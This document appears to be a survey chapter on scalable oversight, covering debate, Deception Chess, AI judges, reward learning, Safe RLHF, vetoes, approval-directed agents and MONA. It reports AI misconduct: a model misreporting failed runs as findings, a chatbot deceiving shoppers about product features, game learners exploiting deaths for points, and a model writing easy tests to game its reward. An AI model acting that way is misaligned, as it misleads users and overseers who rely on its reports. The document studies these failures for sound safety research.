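Two stages are better than one, but a third adds more risk than it removes. If the overseer started with no advantage, one stage would be best, but it would succeed only 9% of the time. Adding stages therefore matters less than finding a form of oversight that favours the overseer from the start.

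Debate looked more promising in this respect. On the main set of questions, better judges were right more often, and better debaters were not much harder to judge. In the code game, stronger opponents won more often, but only because more of their altered programs worked as intended. They were no better at hiding a fault once they had made one.

All the overseers were AI models, so the results may not apply to people. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, and many of their hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. The 400-point estimates come from fitted lines, with no direct test of a chain of overseers. They are best read as a warning that oversight can fail quickly as the gap grows, at a speed that depends on the task.

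### A weak player with stronger advisers

Researchers can test this with people in chess, because the judge can be a weak player and they can later use an engine to check which advice was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training one chess program to help a player and another to make the player lose, without telling the player which one was giving the advice.

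A deceptive adviser has to suggest moves that look good to this player but turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. It therefore has to understand people as well as chess. The best move may look strange to the player, so an honest adviser may struggle to get it accepted. The honest adviser also can't prove its honesty by what it says, since a deceptive adviser could say the same thing.

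Miller and colleagues also show when to follow advice without understanding it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. A guess wins 10% of the time. If the adviser is honest with probability 20%, following the advice wins 20% of the time, so it beats guessing even though the adviser is probably lying. This reasoning is safe only if opening a wrong door does no harm beyond missing the prize, because if one door hid a bomb, a lying adviser would name that door.

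Volunteers later played a version called Deception Chess with human advisers. A weak player faced a computer and received advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose.

The weak player won the first published game but judged the advisers poorly, ending with a 70% belief that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. The liars had spent much of the game giving good advice to build trust, and one of them talked the player out of a poor move that the honest adviser had recommended. Later, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position. Everyone else found this suspicious, and the player chose another move.

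In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost. The decisive mistake was capturing a rook, which let the computer take the beginner's queen. The honest adviser called the capture a terrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner followed one of the liars. The advisers had mostly discussed general principles, because the beginner could not follow more than a move or two of analysis. That made it hard for the honest adviser to show why one plausible principle mattered more than another.

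Two games are too few to show that honest advice stops working once the gap is large enough. One win in two is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The second player was also confused about chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars. Nobody knows how either player would have done against the same computer without advice. If advice raised a player's winning rate from 30% to 50%, a study would need about 90 games with advisers and 90 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and these games took more than two hours each.

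### Asking experts only what is wrong

Sometimes nobody can say which answer is right, but several people can each rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

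Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and each answer has its own specialist. The operator picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the operator has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the operator knows one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.

A system that chose the correct answer can't have chosen the rejected one. A system that chose a wrong answer has a 1 in (*K* − 1) chance of having chosen the rejected one. If the system avoids the rejected answer in a share *q* of these cases, its accuracy is therefore

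(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time is right about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time. Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so at 70% accuracy the operator needs about 3.9 rejections to get as precise an estimate as one full answer gives. With ten possible answers, the operator needs about 12.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate in place of true accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved. But the estimate describes performance over many questions, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to approve a particular answer.

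The method is sensitive to the specialists' mistakes. In the example with four answers, if 5% of the rejected answers were correct, the formula would estimate the accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time at about 61%. As with any answer key that the teachers write, this penalty grows as the system overtakes them. The random choice of specialist also matters, because if specialists rejected only answers that nobody would take seriously, the system would avoid nearly all of them and appear almost perfect.

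All this requires a list that includes the right answer, and nobody could write such a list for a new kind of proof or an unfamiliar strategy. Specialists could still review a complicated plan in a similar way, each checking it only for faults in their own field. Their approval would mean that none of them had found a fault, which is a much weaker claim than saying the plan will work.

### AI judges

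Developers also have AI models grade other models' work, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. A strong model may detect errors that no person would. But a judge that resembles the learner will probably rate the same things highly. In the worked example, it would overrate the same bad actions as the learner.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round the group gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the group's standards for its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

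One example shows why self-assessment is risky. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A second copy of Astra grading the report might well have accepted the finding for the same reasons.

The next round tested this weakness more directly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The best model in that round, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% by the group's standards, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. The group's staff judged which work was better, and they may favour their own house style. But the work was for them, so satisfying them was part of the task.

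Greater ability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were not fairer judges of their own work and were sometimes less fair.

Before relying on an AI judge, an operator can measure its bias toward AI work. They could collect 100 pairs of human and AI work where experts preferred the human version without knowing the source, then count how often the judge chooses the AI version. That would give the rate to within about ten percentage points. A judge from a different developer may be less biased, but models trained on similar text can still share mistakes. If the operator trains the learner on the judge's scores, they should keep measuring, because training will favour whatever the judge overrates.

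## Separating what people want from what they think will work

Even when nobody has misled the judge, a rejection can be hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor rejects an AI system's treatment plan. The doctor may expect the plan to fail, or may expect it to work but object to what it would put the patient through. The rejection alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters because a system that predicts results better than the doctor has reason to discount the doctor's forecast but not the objection.

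An operator might hope to tell them apart by watching what people do in enough different situations. Without further assumptions, this is impossible.

### Why behaviour can't reveal both goals and skill

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives every action in every situation a value from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

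Suppose the observer knows exactly which move a chess player would make in every position. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Skilfully, with some mistakes |
| To lose | With the same planner reversed, so that attempts to lose produce good moves |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of moves |
| To make exactly these moves | By always taking the most wanted move |
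| To avoid exactly these moves | By always taking the least wanted move |

More observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything the player would do. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores that function. So if a system has to act on its guess, any policy it follows will, under some reward function, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

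When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. But the last three explanations in the table are barely longer than that program, because each adds only a line or two of code. The player who wants to lose is also about as simple as the player who wants to win, since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

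They argue that the true explanation is probably longer because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe what these people wanted, someone would have to decide how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

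### Assumptions that get around the problem

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A true explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The argument might also prove too much, because it seems to apply to physics. A law that lists every event in history would fit all the evidence, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws.

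A physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that predicts correctly, but a system meant to serve somebody's goals also has to tell those goals apart from the person's mistakes, even when two ways of doing so predict the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation would also sometimes mean choosing between explanations of very similar length. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, the explanation that the player wants to win is about 1,000 times as probable as a rival that is ten bits longer. But rewriting the programs in another computer language could change their lengths by more than ten bits.

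People judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that an AI system would need some too. The usual assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the explanation that a chess player who keeps making strong moves wants to lose. But if many people make the same mistake repeatedly, the system will take the mistake for a preference. A system that watched professionals avoid moves like AlphaGo's move 37 might conclude that they disliked such moves for their own sake.

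Another approach is to assume either what people want or what they believe, and infer the other from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. By also placing some limits on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer from the serves how each player thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. One can instead assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer what they want, but that is a poor assumption when the learner has surpassed the teacher, because some of the teacher's beliefs are then probably wrong.

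Different kinds of evidence can also be combined. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as ruling out some reward functions, so each new kind can narrow the set that remains. The simplest way to add a new kind is to ask people what they meant. Their answers are also behaviour, and they help only if people try to answer truthfully. But it is much easier to believe that people try to be truthful than that they act well in a field where the system outperforms them.

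### Asking two questions instead of one

An operator could ask the doctor, "Do you expect this plan to work?" and "If it did work, would you still object?" A no to the first question is a judgment about whether the plan will work, while a yes to the second expresses a value that should constrain which plans the system chooses.

The best evidence that separate questions help comes from language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. The raters also checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Raters who have to pick one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against harm, and they may do so differently.

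Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about harm, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall judgement. These differences are larger than they look, because two people guessing between two answers would agree half the time. If each comparison has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, the figures imply that a rater is right about 81% of the time on helpfulness, 79% on harm and 74% on the overall judgement. When researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, but less than 80% of the overall ones.

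The two answers also carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), which covers a related set of ratings, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and whether people had marked it safe.

But separating harm from helpfulness does not fully separate values from forecasts, because a judgement of harm, like a veto, usually includes a prediction. This is why the doctor's second question asks them to assume that the plan works. Even then, the doctor has to imagine the result, which people often do badly.

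### Rating before and after the outcome

The operator can show the person what happened and ask for a new rating, which then doesn't depend on their imagination. If what they want hasn't changed, a change in their rating shows how wrong their forecast was.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the shopper bought had the required resolution. A larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings.

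Two hundred people then each received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. In the table, the real benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

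| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to raise their hopes, for example by claiming that products had features they lacked. Its rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once people saw the outcome. Their requirements had not changed between the two ratings, so the fall reflects their mistaken expectations.

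The simulation worked because the chatbot's claims could not affect it. If the chatbot promised a resolution that the television lacked, the simulated purchase still went badly. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by talking up a product. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice by accident, and rating outcomes can bring back reward hacking if the system can influence how those outcomes look. The shopping task was also unusually simple because one fact settled whether the purchase met the requirement, whereas many decisions have effects that take years to appear.

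### An example with 100 rejected actions

Suppose people reject 100 of a system's proposed actions. The operator tries all 100 in a simulation or another setting where mistakes can be undone, and shows people the outcomes. They now accept 80 of the actions, and the operator asks why they still object to the other 20.

| After seeing the outcome | Actions | What the rejection probably meant |
|---|---|---|
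| They accept the action | 80 | A mistaken forecast |
| They object because it failed | 12 | A correct forecast |
| It worked, but they still object | 8 | A value constraint |

Of the 92 rejections that rested on a forecast, 12 (13%) were right, so the operator should not train the system to avoid all 100 rejected actions. But the other 8 objections would apply even to a perfect forecaster. The operator should look for what those 8 actions have in common, such as hiding something from a patient, because the system will mostly face new cases.

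The rejections may still be useful as warnings. Suppose the operator also shows people the outcomes of 100 actions they approved, and they find 5 of those outcomes unacceptable. A rejected action is then four times as likely as an approved one to have an unacceptable outcome. Blocking all 100 rejected actions avoids 20 unacceptable outcomes but gives up 80 acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if an unacceptable outcome does, on average, more than four times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, which could be true in surgery but would not be in Go.

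Checking approved actions is also important, because most of the shoppers' mistakes were approvals. They liked the advice until they saw what they had bought.

With only a hundred cases, the true share of rejections that people would withdraw could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, and the share that are value constraints from 4% to 15%. People may also accept an outcome because they have got used to it or because the system has described it well.

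Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose 30 of the rejected actions were gambles, each with a 10% chance of serious harm. About 27 would turn out fine, and people would probably accept them afterwards, even though they were right to object. The operator could reduce this by simulating each action many times and showing people the range of outcomes.

### Having different people judge each part

The person who best predicts a result is not always the person who should decide whether it is acceptable. A hospital could ask specialists, or the AI system if it has a better record, what a treatment is likely to do. Patients could then say which of those results they would accept. The hospital can check the forecasts against what happens, but it doesn't need to test patients' answers about their own lives in this way.

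The weak point is the description the forecaster gives the patients. If it leaves out a side effect, the patients can't object to it. A system that writes the descriptions could also learn to word them to win acceptance, as the shopping chatbot did. Somebody else should therefore check the descriptions against real outcomes, including those of treatments that patients accepted.

When the same person has to judge both what is wanted and what will work, the operator can try to work out what that person believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot hand earned approval by placing itself in front of a ball, so that it seemed to be grasping it. People sincerely approved of the grasp they thought they saw. The paper proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the person thought had happened. The proposal is still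 theoretical, and it requires a good model of people's beliefs, which is hard to get for the same reason that goals are hard to infer from behaviour.

### Reading a preference as a judgement of regret

The methods described so far collect more information from people. A system can also learn more from ordinary comparisons if it has a better theory of what people are comparing.

In a common form of training, people watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. The usual theory is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Let *V* be the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given situation onwards.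 If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − (reward during the clip + *V*(end)).

The chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the regret of clip 2 minus the regret of clip 1.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and loses one point per step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual theory predicts that people will choose at random. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret theory therefore predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first. In Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the usual theory treats nearly all clips as equally good.

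Knox and colleagues prove that a learner given unlimited comparisons made according to regret can recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. This is not always possible under the usual theory. If the van gained a point per step instead of losing one, its best policy would be never to arrive. But that change adds the same amount to every clip of the same length, so the usual theory predicts the same preferences.

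Regret can also account for luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 points or winning *w*. The gamble is worth taking only if *w* is more than 10. People who judge outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether *w* is 9 or 11. If they always give this ranking, a learner can't tell from it whether to gamble. The full version of regret compares the chosen action's expected result with that of the best action, so the best choice has no regret even if it turns out badly.

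To test the regret theory, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game whose rewards were amounts of money, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Under the regret theory, the choices people made had a typical probability of 57%, a modest improvement over 54% under the usual theory and 50% for guessing. With few comparisons, the regret theory led to near-perfect driving more often than the usual theory, but with many comparisons both led to near-perfect driving.

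The theory assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, so it can separate goals from skill only if the teacher is already skilled. Knox and colleagues note that the assumption is less true of people with less expertise. It would have failed at move 37, where the professionals saw a large regret although there was little or none. A learner that treated their judgement as correct would have had to infer a different goal, perhaps something other than winning.

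*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they are judging by reward. The learner then uses a measure of how much worse each action is than the best one as its reward. If that measure comes from a mistaken teacher, a learner that maximises it one step at a time will do what the teacher thinks best. Its reward is then very close to one of the degenerate explanations, in which the chess player's only goal is to make exactly these moves.

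People can probably judge either a decision or its outcome, depending on the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training raters and designing the questions so that their answers fit the preference model the learner uses. This seems sensible for operators generally, since a learner can make better use of an answer if its model matches what the rater was trying to judge.

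### When to stop following orders

If a system can learn what people want from their orders, it could eventually serve those people better by disobeying some of the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when this is true in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person knows what they want and orders a robot to take a particular action. The person sometimes orders the wrong action, but is more likely to order better actions than worse ones. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate.

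"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with following every order. If the robot's model of the person is right and it makes the best use of the orders, this advantage is never negative. It is zero throughout only if the person never makes a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, the advantage grew as the robot learned, and the robot obeyed less often. Eventually it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from such a robot, but they had to wait longer because their orders revealed less about what they wanted.

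All this can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot driver's model includes only speed and price, and the robot has to choose between a slow, cheap route, a fast, expensive one and one exactly halfway between. The fast route is best if speed matters more and the cheap one if price does, so the robot never prefers the middle route. If the passenger orders the middle route because it passes a pharmacy, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and ignore it. In the simulations, robots with such incomplete models sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed every order.

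Giving the robot extra, irrelevant considerations did much less damage. The robot became more obedient because it could find a possible reason for more of the orders, and it still did better than a robot that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many considerations rather than too few.

Another proposal is to test whether the robot is missing reasons behind people's orders. The robot obeys its first ten orders whether or not it agrees with them. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that were the only order it had received. A robot that acts on the preferences that best explain an order should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing reasons and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing reasons without making the others do worse.

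Like policy shaping, this approach treats people's mistakes as random slips, so it can't correct a misconception they share. If the robot's model included a dislike of odd-looking Go moves, the robot would probably have obeyed an order not to play move 37. This is a drawback of leaning towards obedience, though a small one in a game.

### Maximising reward within a cost limit

Once the operator has separate judgements of what works and what is acceptable, training has to keep them separate. If it adds them into one score, enough success can outweigh any amount of harm.

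Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* on the judgements of harm. The cost model gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the average reward, *J*_R, while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin, *J*_C, at or below zero. They turn this into a single problem with a standard technique, the Lagrangian method:

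minimise over policies, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −*J*_R + λ · *J*_C.

Here λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost, which measures harm. Training raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.5, the first scores 4 and the second 3.5, so training favours the harmful answer. When λ is 1, they score 3 and 4, so training favours the safe one.

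After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on test questions that included deliberate attempts to provoke harm. In comparisons by human judges, the final model gained 364 Elo points over the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of the time. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable λ.

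A limit on the average harm score still allows rare disasters. If 99 answers each score −1 and one scores 90, the average is −0.09, which is within a limit of zero. Several later methods address this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that requires high confidence that a model is safe and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against harm while the model is writing. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original approach to models that also handle images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers do not yet agree that the penalty needs to adjust.

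The limit is also only as reliable as the cost model. The cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but about 85% in the later rounds, after researchers began looking for questions that provoked harmful answers. As with learned step-scorers in mathematics, a policy trained against the cost model can exploit its mistakes. Many versions also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, which may limit the damage. Diplodocus's anchor similarly kept it near human play in Diplomacy.

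### Vetoes during training

A penalty discourages an action only after the learner has tried it. If even one attempt would be unacceptable, somebody has to block the action before it happens.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in three old video games in *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four and a half hours, a person watched a learner play in slow motion and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe". A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in the table-tennis game Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action, and the game carried out a safe one instead. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's blocking and took over for the rest of training.

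The overseer had to ignore merely bad play and block only unacceptable actions, so they needed no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent at the last moment. Losing a point at Pong would have been much harder to block, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

The learners caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still became good players. In Road Runner, the death rate fell to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Learners that received penalties but no vetoes never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything they could gain in a game, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain, but the Pong learner kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes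 rose from one in a billion to 30%.

Road Runner was harder because a learner could raise its score by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to catch it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like that to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's recorded vetoes and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that is better at searching will test limits like the Blocker more thoroughly.

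The method also takes a lot of human time. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. An untrained learner attempted a catastrophe about every 166 observations, so the work took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one every 100,000 observations, and the same work would take about 110 days. A safer learner therefore takes longer to supervise in this way, unless somebody steers it towards dangerous situations.

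More recent robotics research aims to reduce the demands on the overseer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats a person stepping in as a negative reward, without assuming their correction was close to the best action. This suits a teacher who can recognise trouble but no longer knows the best way out of it. In *UniIntervene++* itself, a second AI agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency, but this helps only if they recognise the emergency in time.

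## Keeping each action within what people approve

A veto rules out a few actions and leaves the learner free to choose among the rest. A stricter design lets the learner take only actions that people would actively approve. Such a learner can't carry out a plan that looks bad to its overseer, whether or not it is bad. How much ability the learner gives up depends largely on how the overseer reaches a judgement.

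### Predicting the overseer's verdict

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this kind of system in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In *Approval directed agents*, the version of his essay published on Arbital, Christiano contrasts this with pursuing a goal. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good. The quality of the approval-directed program's moves is therefore limited by the weaker player, whether that is the program or the overseer.

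Christiano gives several reasons why the agent may still do better than the overseer. The agent only predicts the ratings, so the overseer doesn't have to spend time giving them. The agent can therefore predict how the overseer would rate an action after days of thought, with powerful computers and many assistants, even though nobody could do this for every real decision. The agent could also help the overseer judge better, or act as overseer for a more powerful successor.

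The overseer can also judge much smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than its final move. If a program made millions of such choices, each as well as a person could with hours to think, its moves could be far better than that person's. A professional Go player who would have refused to play AlphaGo's move 37 might still have agreed to examine it a little longer, and the search might then have shown that it was good.

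In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that judging an action takes less knowledge than judging its final results. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. To guide the agent, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain it given everything the agent knows, not which box actually does. This is still hard when the agent knows more than the overseer. Christiano hopes that AI assistants can make up for what the overseer doesn't know, but calls it an open question whether, say, a week of work with them would inform a person well enough. The agent might also choose actions that distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them.

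The overseer doesn't have to be as fast as the agent. In an essay on what he calls "act-based agents", also on Arbital, Christiano writes that a person could take days to evaluate a decision the agent makes in seconds. He intends this arrangement to be temporary, lasting at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as today.

The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives across. If the overseer instead gives 0.999 to a needless detour, the agent expects slightly more than 0.999 for the detour and still 0.99 for driving across, so it takes the detour.

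Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail more gently than one with the wrong goal. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, and people will soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

### Doubts about predicted approval

All this depends on the agent predicting approval correctly. Christiano thinks the most important predictions are easy, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, is less optimistic. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a system that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity. This rule could fit ordinary cases well but favour something terrible and irreversible in an unusual case, because the quantity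 is not quite what people care about.

Christiano replies that this would be an obviously bad prediction. People often say which actions they would consider catastrophic mistakes, and any system that can predict people should be able to connect what they say with what they would approve. The agent also doesn't have to get every strange case right at the first attempt, as long as it notices when it is unsure and asks.

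Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, finds Christiano's optimism more convincing for typical human actions than for the action with the highest rating. Suppose an agent can choose among a million actions, and its predictor wrongly gives ten terrible ones the top rating. An agent that chose at random would pick a terrible action about once in 100,000 tries, while an agent that always took the top-rated action would do so nearly every time. A predictor's rare mistakes therefore become more dangerous as the agent considers more actions.

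Yudkowsky also doubts that good judgement about small steps adds up to good judgement about the whole. If kind people carried out a program's instructions one at a time without knowing what the program did, their kindness would not affect the result. A Go professional could approve every multiplication inside KataGo's network and have no idea whether the move was good. Christiano agrees that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He plans to start with weak agents that aren't working towards anything harmful, and to combine them only in ways that keep this true. He wants to test by experiment whether people can divide hard thinking into such pieces.

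In March 2026 Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's proposal, reassessed the idea. Byrnes doesn't expect Christiano's training methods for such agents to produce very powerful systems, but thinks the underlying idea may still be useful, based on an analogy with people. Someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty usually won't trick that person into thinking they are honest. The trick might win approval later, but they can imagine how appalled the admired person would be by the plan now. A system that judged plans by its overseer's present standards would likewise reject a plan to manipulate the overseer.

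Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. Such a system would consider far more plans than people could inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may come to differ from the real person. And because the substitute imitates that person, it can't evaluate a physics idea they have never heard of. Byrnes doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI.

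### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues address a narrower problem with a method they could test. In *multi-step reward hacking*, a learner gets an undeserved high score through a series of actions, at least two of which work only in combination. People may see nothing wrong with any single action. The method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), removes the learner's incentive to plan such a series, even if nobody could recognise the trick.

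In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action includes all the rewards that follow it. With a discount factor γ, training favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Under MONA, training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*_I + *r*_A,

where *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the overseer's approval. Each step of training works like this:

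1. The learner takes an action.
2. The overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. Training adjusts the policy using that forecast and any immediate reward.
4. Later rewards affect how the learner chooses later actions, but not this one.

Suppose action A earns 0.3 points now and sets up a trick worth 5 points later, while action B earns 0.6 now and leads to 1 point earned honestly later. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours A by 5.3 to 1.6. MONA counts only the immediate reward, so it favours B by 0.6 to 0.3. A MONA learner can still prepare for the distant future, but only in ways the overseer can see are useful.

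Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. A learner has an incentive to control something if the arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each situation affects the next, so the learner has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the learner has an incentive to control those two and the situation they depend on, but nothing later.

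The learner therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also doesn't cover habits a model acquired before this training. And a learner could find a multi-step trick by accident if the first step looked good, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for tricks.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

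In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, but not for whether the ten tests covered the whole problem. The model was then rewarded for passing its own tests, so it could cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, and the right answer to all ten tests is "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets full marks.

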